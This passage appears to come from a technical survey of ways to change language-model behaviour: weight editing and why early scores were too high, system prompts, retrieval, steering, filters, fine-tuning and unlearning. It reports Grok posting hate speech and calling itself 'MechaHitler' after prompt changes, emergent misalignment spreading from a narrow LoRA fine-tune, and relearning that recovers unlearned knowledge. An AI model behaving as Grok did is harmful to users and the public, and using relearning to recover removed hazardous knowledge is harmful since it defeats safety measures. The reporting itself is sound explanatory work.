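The protected key keeps its value, but the unprotected one changes more than under ROME. With only two dimensions, protecting both keys would make the edit impossible. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for edits, but each completed edit adds more knowledge to protect.

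Other methods leave the original weights alone and keep new facts in a separate memory. Mitchell and colleagues introduced SERAC along with their definition of an edit's scope. It uses a classifier to check whether a question concerns a stored edit. If it does, a small second model answers using that edit. GRACE stores keys and values in a list beside one layer and substitutes a stored value when the current activations are close enough to its key. WISE keeps a separately edited set of weights, and a router chooses between these and the originals.

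These memories make locality easier to achieve and edits easier to remove, but they depend on recognising which questions each edit applies to. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Edits, More Stable* that the memories also grow with every edit and can slow the model down.

### Why the early scores were too high

By 2025, many editing methods had near-perfect scores on the usual tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six of them under more realistic conditions. They edited in the correct answers to questions that a model had got wrong, then asked the questions again. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. Their test set, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three existing general-knowledge collections.

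The largest problem with the older tests was a procedure called teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester attaches the correct answer to the question, and the model predicts all the answer's tokens in a single pass. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the edited model would start with "Albert" and, in ordinary use, might continue with "Einstein". Under teacher forcing, the test counts one mistake, supplies "Wilhelm" and checks the next word. The model may then get "Conrad" and "Röntgen" right and score two out of three, even though it would not have given that answer on its own.

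Teacher forcing also reveals how long the answer should be. Yang and colleagues separated the two effects in a test of 3,000 questions on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. When the model had to produce the words itself but the test still cut the output at the correct length, ROME's score fell only from 98.5% to 96.7%. With another language model judging the answers, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% when the output was cut to length to 47.8% when the model also had to stop by itself.

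Many of the failures started with the right answer. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the correct name over and over. A user could still find the answer in some of these replies, so the low scores don't mean every failed edit left the old fact in place. But a customer-service assistant that can't finish a sentence properly after an edit still isn't fit for release.

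Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another, as a developer might over several months. The table shows their results on QAEdit for Llama-2-7b-chat. FT-M is a restricted form of fine-tuning, and MEND uses a second network trained to calculate edits.

| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
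| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

After the 1,000 edits, GRACE still had a perfect locality score, but the model had learned almost none of the new answers. GRACE behaves much like the deliberately bad program that responds only to an exact match. Adding ordinary task instructions before the question cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing.

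The locate-then-edit methods failed because each change disturbed earlier ones. In a smaller trial with MEMIT, five batches of 20 edits caused a sharp loss of facts from the first batch. MEMIT did better when it calculated all 1,000 edits together, but still stayed below 30%. New facts about the world arrive over time, so a developer using this approach would need to restart from the original model and recalculate every edit at each update.

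In 2024, several teams found that editing could also damage a model's performance on unrelated tasks, sometimes after only a few dozen edits. Developers of later methods have therefore made stability over many successive edits a main goal.

### Negations and implied facts

An edited model may repeat a new answer without using it correctly in other sentences. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this by adding the word "not". In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not give the same word after "is not".

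They made 2,000 edits with each of nine locate-then-edit methods. After AlphaEdit's changes to Llama-3-8B, the model still completed sentences ending in "is not" with the new answer in 53% to 88% of cases on three sets of facts. They also edited in negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". When they then asked for the fact itself, such as her mother language, the model gave the answer that the edit had ruled out, in this case "English", 73% to 87% of the time across the same sets.

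Language models sometimes mishandle "not" even without editing, so the edits may not have caused all the failures in the first test. This is a weaker explanation for the reverse test, where the edit produced the answer it was supposed to deny. Liu and colleagues think the editing method itself causes the problem. It searches for the easiest way to make a subject's name lead to a certain word, and it can succeed without using the rest of the sentence.

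They describe this as a conflict between precise editing and real understanding, which they say better tuning can't remove. But their results vary between sets of facts. On the fourth set, the model gave the new answer after "is not" in only 4% of cases, although it also gave the new answer to ordinary prompts less often than on the other sets, at 65%.

In another test, edited models had to judge whether the edited statement was true or false. After editing with MEMIT on one set, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer directly in 93.4% of cases but judged the corresponding statement true in only 37.3%. That is below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the model often still relied on the old fact.

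Implied facts are even harder to change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* found that the methods of 2023 often failed to make the other changes that followed from an edit. In its example, moving Rome to France should change many other facts. The lookup picture suggests one reason for the failures. The edit is attached to the key for "Rome", and a question about the country of the Colosseum doesn't contain that name. The model may work out that the Colosseum is in Rome only after the calculation has passed the edited layer.

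Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, made roughly 3,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, then tested it on questions that combine an edited fact with another fact. The model answered 7.9% of these questions correctly when edited with AlphaEdit and 18.4% when edited with their own method, GLIME. Even with GLIME, someone who edited in a new president would usually get a wrong answer to a question about the president's spouse or birthplace.

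### Hundreds of thousands of edits

The strongest counterexamples to the finding that methods collapse within 1,000 edits are newer methods, including RLEdit and UltraEdit. Ma and colleagues found that these methods share a step called lifelong normalisation, which explains much of their stability.

For each new fact, the software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change a layer's output to make the new answer more likely. Gradients for different facts partly point in the same direction, so this shared part would build up if the software applied them unchanged. For example, 20,000 changes of 0.001 in one direction add up to 20, but the same number of changes at right angles to one another have a combined length of only about 0.14.

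Lifelong normalisation keeps a running average of the gradients and subtracts it from each new one, which removes most of what the gradients have in common. It also divides by the running spread so that no single edit is unusually large. The software then calculates the change to the weights with a formula that penalises large changes. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, changes for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular and stay limited in size. One assumption is that the typical gradient shifts less and less as editing continues. They couldn't check this directly, but their running estimates were consistent with it.

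The averages become more accurate with every edit, so early edits can make later ones more successful. The researchers used this in their method, StableEdit, by beginning with a set of practice edits. StableEdit also removes correlations between the numbers in the gradient.

The tests of StableEdit used about 20,000 edits on each of four sets of facts. After these edits on a set called UltraEditBench, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 88.9% of the questions and 85.5% of rephrased ones. With AlphaEdit, it gave the new answer to 4.5% of the same questions, and with MEMIT, 0.7%, although AlphaEdit reached 86.1% on another set. StableEdit took a tenth of a second per edit, compared with six seconds for AlphaEdit.

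With 500,000 edits based on real changes in Wikidata, a public database of facts, the results were lower but did not collapse:

| Model, after 500,000 edits | New answer before editing | New answer after editing | Same, for rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.1% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.9% | 72.4% | 66.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 30.0% | 71.5% | 65.0% |

The researchers also ran series of up to two million edits on UltraEditBench. To check general ability, they tested Llama-3-8B on five language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, at intervals up to 30,000 edits. Its performance stayed close to the original model's, but fell quickly when it was edited with methods that lacked normalisation. These basic classification tasks could miss damage to skills such as programming or mathematics.

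After about 20,000 edits, Mistral-7B answered 79% of direct questions correctly, up from 39%. On questions that combine two facts, its accuracy rose only from 30% to 37%.

StableEdit's locality scores also need careful reading, because they measure accuracy on unrelated questions rather than agreement with the original model. Mistral-7B answered 31% of the unrelated UltraEditBench questions correctly before editing and 68% afterwards, so many of its answers must have changed.

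### Do realistic tests support the newer methods?

Ma and colleagues used the standard tests, which compare the model's tokens with the expected ones, and acknowledge that these tests may not fully capture whether an edit has worked. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied stricter tests to UltraEdit, which StableEdit builds on, and to two other methods. Their results carry extra weight because Gu and Huang also helped develop UltraEdit.

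Researchers made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. They tested the edits with and without teacher forcing, and also with multiple-choice questions whose options included both the model's old answer and the new one.

| | New answer, with teacher forcing | New answer, without it | New answer chosen in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
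| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

Teacher forcing raised even the unedited model's score from 18% to 46%, so teacher-forced scores can't be a good measure of what an edit has added. The most worrying results are the multiple-choice scores for RLEdit and UltraEdit, which barely improved after editing. An edited model may give the new fact in answer to an open question but still pick the old one when asked to choose between the two. AlphaEdit did much better on multiple choice, but its performance on general tests fell steadily as the number of edits increased.

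Gu and colleagues also edited the same facts twice more, first to replace the new answers with false ones and then to restore the new answers. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the intended answer in 79.4% of cases after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. This is a problem for facts that change repeatedly, such as who holds an office.

An edit may also appear to work in tests but fail when a model reasons before it answers. *CRANE* (2026) describes an attempt to make such a model identify a photograph of the UNAM Central Library in Mexico as Brasenose College, Oxford. With teacher forcing, the edit appeared almost perfect. When the model could write freely, it correctly identified the library in its reasoning, dismissed the edited fact and gave the original answer.

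Teacher forcing can also weaken the edit itself when someone wants to add several facts from a passage. During editing, the model normally predicts each word given all the earlier words, so later facts look easy to predict even if the model hasn't learned them. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that many methods that edit this way produce models that struggle to recall the facts without the original passage, especially facts near its end.

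The evidence for GLIME is better. Jung and colleagues tested it without teacher forcing, and after roughly 3,000 edits, Llama-3.1-8B gave the new answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 60.4% for AlphaEdit. On rephrased questions, the scores were 80.0% and 51.4%. GLIME trains a few middle layers on each new fact together with three earlier edits and some examples of good and bad replies on other subjects. It also blocks changes in directions that earlier edits used. However, its locality score in the same test was only 37.9%, which means the edits often changed the model's answers to unrelated questions.

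Realistic tests therefore support the claim that someone can make thousands of edits without destroying a model of this size, but they don't yet justify treating an edited fact like a corrected line in a database. Yang, Liu, Ma, Gu, Jung and their colleagues all evaluated edits on open-weight models with six to eight billion weights. None of them tested an edit in a released product or gave an example of a developer relying on this technique with real customers.

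An organisation that wants to correct a handful of facts in an open-weight model could still try editing its weights. If a bank edited in the name of its new chief executive, it would need to test the model with free-text questions about her, multiple-choice questions, and questions about facts that follow from her appointment. It would also need to ask about her predecessor, then repeat its ordinary tests on unrelated subjects.

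Anyone else with a copy of the weights can use the same methods to insert false information. ROME leaves a recognisable trace because every row of the matrix it adds is a multiple of the same list of numbers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how investigators may use this pattern to identify the edited layer.

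## What can be changed while the weights stay fixed?

A bank that uses a commercial model through an API can change the text that goes into the model and control what happens to the text that comes out, but it can't edit its new chief executive's name into the weights. End users can change some of the input too, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can also steer it.

### Settings and custom instructions

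A setting is a switch in a product's ordinary software. When a user turns off web search, for example, the software stops giving the model access to the search tool, so the model can't search no matter what it writes. Custom instructions are sentences that the user writes once, such as "Use metric units and keep answers short". The software adds them to the text of each conversation, and the model usually follows them but isn't forced to.

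With custom instructions, users can ask for things that no menu offers, and they can delete a sentence as easily as they added it. Finding out why an instruction failed is harder. The model may have overlooked it, or the higher-ranking system prompt may contradict it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, warns that people may attribute behaviour to the model when it comes from a choice in the system prompt.

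### Why a system prompt doesn't bind the model

A deploying organisation usually writes its own system prompt, so it can read every instruction and restore an earlier version within minutes. But it can't be sure how the model will respond to it. Ordinary software carries out a line of code the same way every time, whereas a language model uses the tokens in the system prompt and the user's message that follows to calculate a probability for every possible next token. An instruction to answer only in French makes French words far more likely, but English words keep some probability, and how much depends on the weights and the rest of the conversation.

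*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) measured how consistently Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, followed a system prompt over a conversation. The system prompt required replies in French, while the user repeatedly asked in English for the next chapter. French made up 90% of the first replies and 81% to 87% of later ones, and 78% of the 32 conversations stayed in French for all eight turns. When the researchers altered the model's internal calculations to increase its attention to the system prompt, 84% to 91% stayed in French throughout. With so few conversations, the improvement could be due to chance.

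Small changes to a prompt can also affect whether a model follows its instructions. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, started from 541 prompts with requirements that software can check, such as a minimum number of words. They built a set of ten similar prompts around each by rewording it, adding a harmless extra requirement, or changing a number or the task. GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts but satisfied all ten prompts in about 78% of the sets.

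Part of that drop comes from requiring ten passes in a row. A model that failed 4.1% of prompts at random would manage this only 66% of the time. The 78% is therefore a better guide to how often a service will fail someone when many people make similar requests than to how sensitive GPT-5 is to wording. A trial with the smaller Qwen3-8B gives more direct evidence of sensitivity, because changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many prompts fail.

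### Many instructions at once

Real system prompts contain many instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint from July, tested five models by having them write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules never changed, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned certain words. A program checked every rule, and a response counted as perfect only if it followed them all.

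| Perfect responses | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Some decline is unavoidable, because every extra rule is another chance to fail. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, and failures were independent, it would still have followed all 40 in 77% of its essays. It did so in only 24%, so the rules must have made one another harder to follow. One likely reason is that dozens of required words have to fit into an essay of limited length.

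The test is stricter than most uses of a chatbot require, since breaking one of 80 style rules may not matter. But promising a customer a refund when the prompt forbids it is a serious failure, and whoever writes the prompt can't choose which rule the model will break.

Eliav found no layout that worked best for every model. The share of its 40 rules that Gemini Flash followed was about 18 percentage points lower when the rules were written in prose instead of plain lines. Some of its responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its private checking of the rules. For the other four models, the share changed by less than one point. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.

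The effect of having a system prompt at all varies between models. In a trial with 50 samples, *One Battle After Another* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro followed instructions noticeably worse without the system prompt describing the task, while Llama 4 did about 2% better on one measure.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts that tag it on the social network X. In May 2025 it began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). In a statement reproduced by the news site IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on May 14, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and stop employees from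 changing them without review.

In the July case, according to xAI, an update to software upstream of the bot caused the bot to add outdated instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. xAI says the language model itself was not the cause.

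xAI identified the responsible lines by experimentally removing parts of the instructions. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and a third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. A company could have good reasons to give a chatbot either of the last two instructions, but in a thread that already contained hate speech, those two led Grok to match what other people had written. xAI says the combination made Grok ignore its core values in some cases to be engaging.

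xAI then deleted the added instructions and tested the bot again, including on simulations of the threads that had set it off. The company says it normally tests the bot with its system prompt before a release, but not whether this code update went through those tests.

Deleting the instructions could not undo their effects outside the software. Later that month, xAI found that Grok 4, a newer model, searched the web when asked for its surname and came across the "MechaHitler" meme. The company announced that it had changed the prompt to deal with this and with Grok 4's tendency to search for Musk's opinions when asked what it thought (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the prompt itself, xAI noted that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025). The company was using an instruction to suppress behaviour that the weights still produced.

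Prompt changes also moved Grok's politics less than someone reading them might expect. The Decoder summarises a New York Times test which found that xAI's updates up to July 11 had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

### What publishing the prompts made checkable

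Because of the promise xAI made in May, outsiders could see an important change to Grok's public prompt before the July incident. Over the July 4 weekend, the company added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the line on July 8.

Outsiders could not see the text that xAI later blamed. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. The public line had a similar message and was in use at about the same time. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm xAI's conclusion that the added lines caused the posts, or tell how much the public line contributed. Willison also criticises xAI for updating the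 GitHub files by hand and suggests publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

Later events support his concern. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked Grok 4 to rate a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later they all fell between 70 and 75, although xAI had announced no new version. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times. A hidden change to the website's instructions would explain this, and Musk shared a post about such an update, but xAI published no documentation that could confirm or rule it out.

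Like xAI's, Anthropic's published prompts may be incomplete. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared five of them with leaked versions for the same releases and found that the leaked versions were five to eight times as long, with a larger share of their text about tools and a smaller share about safety. The leaked versions come from community collections, so some may be inaccurate or out of date.

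*Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes a stricter system for public services, in which each version of a prompt would be numbered, every change would have a recorded reason, and a log would link each output to the exact version used. An investigator could have used such a log to find out which instructions Grok received before a given post, provided that it recorded the final prompt, including everything the software had added.

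### Correcting facts with documents

If a model has learned a wrong or outdated fact, the organisation deploying it can supply the right one in a document. For example, when a customer asks a bank's model who runs the bank, a search program finds the relevant page in the bank's database and adds it to the prompt, and the model answers from that page. When the chief executive changes, an employee rewrites the page. The page can also state consequences of the change that edits to weights often miss, such as the previous chief executive's retirement.

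The correction works only if the search program finds the page and the model uses it. Eliav tested the second step with an invented encyclopaedia of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could have seen in training. All five models answered at least 98% of questions correctly with up to about 64,000 tokens of it in the prompt. At about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38% when the entries were in plain text and 82% to 87% in the other three formats. Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87% at the largest size, about 512,000 tokens, where plain text was the best format.

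The models never made up an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts missing from the encyclopaedia. That result is less impressive for the longest texts, because some models had begun refusing to answer much more often. When a question contained a false figure, Haiku never declined to answer with the shortest text but declined 90% of the time at 128,000 tokens, even though the text contained the right figure. A bank can avoid many of these refusals by supplying a few relevant pages instead of its whole database.

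Eliav's facts were new to the models, but a correction contradicts something the model learned in training. The test therefore doesn't show how often a model would answer from the bank's page instead of naming the previous chief executive. The bank would have to test that with its own pages.

### Steering the activations

Someone who runs the model on their own computers can bypass words and steer the activations directly. In its simplest form, steering is one addition at one layer, repeated for every token:

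h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the list of activations at that layer, v is a direction that stands for some concept, and a is a single number that sets the strength. To find v, researchers can collect texts that express the concept and texts that don't, run the model on both, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

Suppose a layer has only two units. If texts about baseball produce average activations of (3, 1) and other texts (1, 1), then v = (2, 0), which researchers usually rescale to length 1, giving (1, 0). With a = 4, an activation of (0.5, 2) becomes (4.5, 2). Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets of texts have in common. If all the baseball texts were also cheerful and the others were not, steering with v would add cheerfulness along with baseball.

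The direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder, whose features are already directions in the space of activations. Researchers then often set the feature's strength to a chosen value instead of adding to it. If the feature d has strength s and they want strength t, the formula becomes h′ = h + (t − s)·d.

A small strength a may have no visible effect, while a large one outweighs the text the model is reading. Suppose the activations h have length 10 and the vector v has length 1 and is at right angles to h. With a = 1, adding av turns the activations by only 6°. With a = 10, they turn by 45°. With a = 100, they turn by 84° and point in almost the same direction whatever the user asked. The model's output then tends to stop addressing the question and become repetitive. Someone has to find a strength between these extremes by trial, and the best value differs between concepts.

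### Is steering better than asking?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simpler methods on two open-weight Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of 500 concepts at each of four layers, the aim was to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for responding to the request (r) and for fluency (f). The total was the harmonic mean:

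score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't score well by filling nonsense with the right words.

Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features did worse than both, and worse than steering with the difference of averages. Wu and colleagues also designed a steering method that learns its direction from training examples, and it came close to fine-tuning.

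Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They kept the features that best matched a tag and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several sites, steering then did about as well as fine-tuning had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

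This is good evidence that some features control the concepts in their labels, but weaker evidence that steering can replace fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen picked features that were likely to work, while a developer usually starts with a behaviour to change and may find no suitable feature for it. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original labels. Their topics may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too.

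They suggest that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That advantage matters when judging autoencoders as a scientific tool, but a company choosing a method can make use of it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research. Both teams tested ways to make fairly small models bring up a topic, so their results don't settle whether steering works better than prompting for suppressing a trait such as flattery, where an instruction may fail. Some researchers also use steering directions during training to keep unwanted traits from developing.

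### Filters and fixed rules

A deploying organisation can also check text before it reaches the model or before it reaches the user. A fixed rule, like the bank's limit on unconfirmed transfers, gives the strongest guarantee. If the software withholds every finished reply that contains a string of 16 digits, no such string reaches a customer, as long as the software works correctly and every reply passes through it.

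Like a proof, the guarantee covers only what someone can describe exactly. Hateful language and bad financial advice are hard to describe that way, so developers usually use a second model, called a classifier, to judge each text. The classifier's decision logic is also learned, so it will miss some harmful replies and block some harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked 0.5% of the bank's 10,000 replies a day, 50 customers a day would receive no answer.

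Both kinds of filter leave the model unchanged. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that Grok's account announced during the July incident that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A check before posting could block a post, but the instructions that encouraged such posts would still have been in the prompt.

The same is true of models that use tabular data. A hospital using the pneumonia model could require a doctor to see every asthmatic patient before sending them home, whatever risk the model predicts. That would protect asthmatics whose risk the model underestimates. But the model would still lower the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease, and the hospital would need to discover that problem separately.

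### Choosing between them

| Means | Access needed | To undo it | Precision | Side effects | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | User account | Switch it back | Exact, but only for the options offered | Removes a function even where it would help | None or little |
| Custom instruction or system prompt | User account, or control of the product | Restore the old text | Covers almost any request, without certainty | May change how the model follows other instructions | Extra tokens to process |
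| Retrieved document | Control of the product and its database | Correct or remove the page | One fact at a time, if the search finds it | Long texts can cause mistakes and refusals | A search and extra tokens |
| Steering | Ability to change activations | Stop adding v | Limited by how cleanly v captures the concept | Less relevant and fluent answers as a grows | Almost nothing once v is known |
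| Fixed rule | Control of the surrounding software | Remove the rule | Exact for whatever the rule describes | Blocks harmless text that matches | Almost nothing |
| Classifier | Control of the surrounding software | Switch it off | Depends on the classifier's accuracy | Blocks some harmless text | A run of a second model |

A long system prompt can add a lot of processing in a busy service. With 10,000 conversations a day, a 2,000-token prompt adds 20 million tokens a day, even if the model processes it only once per conversation. Steering avoids these extra tokens, but a bank that uses a model through an API normally can't steer it.

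For the bank, the new chief executive's name belongs in a document, and a request for plain language belongs in the system prompt. Anything that must never happen, such as a large transfer without confirmation, must be blocked by a rule in the software. A fault that appears in hundreds of differently worded conversations is harder to fix in any of these ways. If the assistant keeps agreeing with customers who have misunderstood their mortgage, for example, no single document is wrong, no exact rule describes the bad replies, and an instruction to disagree may work only some of the time.

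## What can a short further training run correct?

If a bank's assistant keeps agreeing with customers who have misunderstood their mortgages, the fault affects a whole category of replies. Developers usually correct such faults by fine-tuning the model on examples of the behaviour they want. The bank could fine-tune an open-weight model, or a commercial one if its developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

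In supervised fine-tuning, the most common form, each example is a prompt with a good reply. The bank might write 2,000 conversations in which a customer says something false about a mortgage and the reply politely corrects it. For each token of a good reply, the training software adds −ln p to a total called the loss, where p is the probability the model gives that token. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, but one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the model changes most where it would have written something else. Preference optimisation, another form, uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

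Fine-tuning avoids the weeks or months of pre-training that make full retraining expensive. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights on a single graphics chip took 28 minutes for one task and 42 for another.

### A correction that can be removed

Those runs used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of weights known as an adapter. Suppose one of the model's matrices, W, turns a list of 4,096 activations into another list of 4,096. It has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

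W′ = W + BA

With a rank of 8, A reduces the 4,096 activations to eight numbers, and B expands them back to 4,096. Training sets only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as W has. The editing method ROME also adds a low-rank matrix, of rank 1, but it calculates the matrix from one fact, whereas LoRA trains its matrix on many examples.

*LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it cut the number of weights to train in GPT-3, which has 175 billion, by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed to a third. But a small adapter can have broad effects. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to produce emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow subject to others.

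*DAgent* (2025) explains that developers can merge the adapter into the model or keep it as a separate plug-in. If the bank keeps the adapter separate, it can switch it on only for conversations about mortgages, and switching it off restores the original model exactly. But the bank can't remove just the part of the adapter that causes a side effect, because training mixes all the changes into the same two matrices.

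### Adding and subtracting changes

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it. Developers can add any multiple of this difference to the old weights:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(old), then θ(new) = θ(old) + λτ

Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights from (0.5, −0.2) to (0.7, −0.5), so the task vector τ is (0.2, −0.3). Adding half of τ to the original weights (λ = 0.5) gives (0.6, −0.35), and subtracting τ (λ = −1) gives (0.3, 0.1). A developer could fine-tune a copy of a model to flatter people, then subtract the task vector from the original to make it flatter less. Halving the change in the weights doesn't necessarily halve the change in behaviour, so the developer has to test several values of λ.

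Task vectors can also interfere with one another. *CATA* (2026) describes models from which developers remove several classes of knowledge, one after another. Accuracy on each class dropped after its removal but partly recovered after later removals. One possible cause is that a later removal reverses part of an earlier weight change. In the example, subtracting τ moves the two weights by (−0.2, +0.3). If the next removal moves them by (+0.1, −0.2), only (−0.1, +0.1) of the first change is left.

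### Does removed knowledge stay removed?

Machine unlearning removes knowledge from a trained model. A developer may want to remove a person's private records, for example, or information that helps people build weapons. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the data. Because full retraining is so expensive, most methods approximate it with a short training run. A simple version raises the loss on the unwanted data instead of lowering it, and trains normally on other data to preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities.

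A model may stop giving the removed information but still hold traces of it in its weights. Researchers look for such traces by training the model again. Any model can learn from the removed data, so if researchers train on that data, they need to compare how quickly the model learns it with how quickly a model that never saw it does. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) made this comparison with small image classifiers. A classifier retrained without certain images needed an average of 4.33 passes through them to learn them, while two classifiers that had unlearned them needed one and two passes.

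*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that language models also tended to recover unlearned content after fine-tuning on a benign dataset that didn't contain it. This is stronger evidence that unlearning had not removed the knowledge. The same recovery could happen in ordinary use, when a customer fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose.

Retraining can bring back removed knowledge even when a model scores well straight after unlearning. *BLADE* (2026) compares eight methods for making a language model forget facts about invented authors. In one test, its own method left far less of the knowledge than the others, scoring 0.01 compared with 0.62 for the next best, but it still did worse after the researchers retrained the model on the removed facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports some progress. Among versions of a model that seem to have forgotten equally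 well, retraining consistently recovers less from those that use the paper's addition to an existing method.

Unlearning may be enough for a model that customers can use only through an API, if they can't fine-tune it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anybody can train the model further, so information that must stay secret should not have been in the training data.

### Forecasting what the training data will do

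Since fine-tuning changes behaviour that the examples don't mention, a developer would like to preview its effects before starting. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed doing this with persona vectors, in work published by Anthropic. A persona vector is a steering direction for a character trait such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Kowal and colleagues give the formula for scoring a training example that consists of a prompt x and a reply y:

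score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, y′ is the reply that the model would currently give to the same prompt, and each a is the list of activations for a reply. Suppose v = (1, 0) and the activations are (3, 5) for the training reply and (1, 4) for the model's own reply. The difference is (2, 1), so the score is 2, and the example should push the model towards the trait. If the model already flatters as much as the training reply does, the score is about zero, because training on the example would add little flattery. The average score over a dataset is a forecast of how far the trait will shift.

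Kowal and colleagues tested whether such scores identify harmful examples. They used four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the rest contained bad medical advice, insecure code, abnormal opinions or mistakes in mathematics. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned again, the unwanted trait became much weaker in every setting. Their own method, which also estimates how each example would change the weights, worked best. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the persona-vector score.

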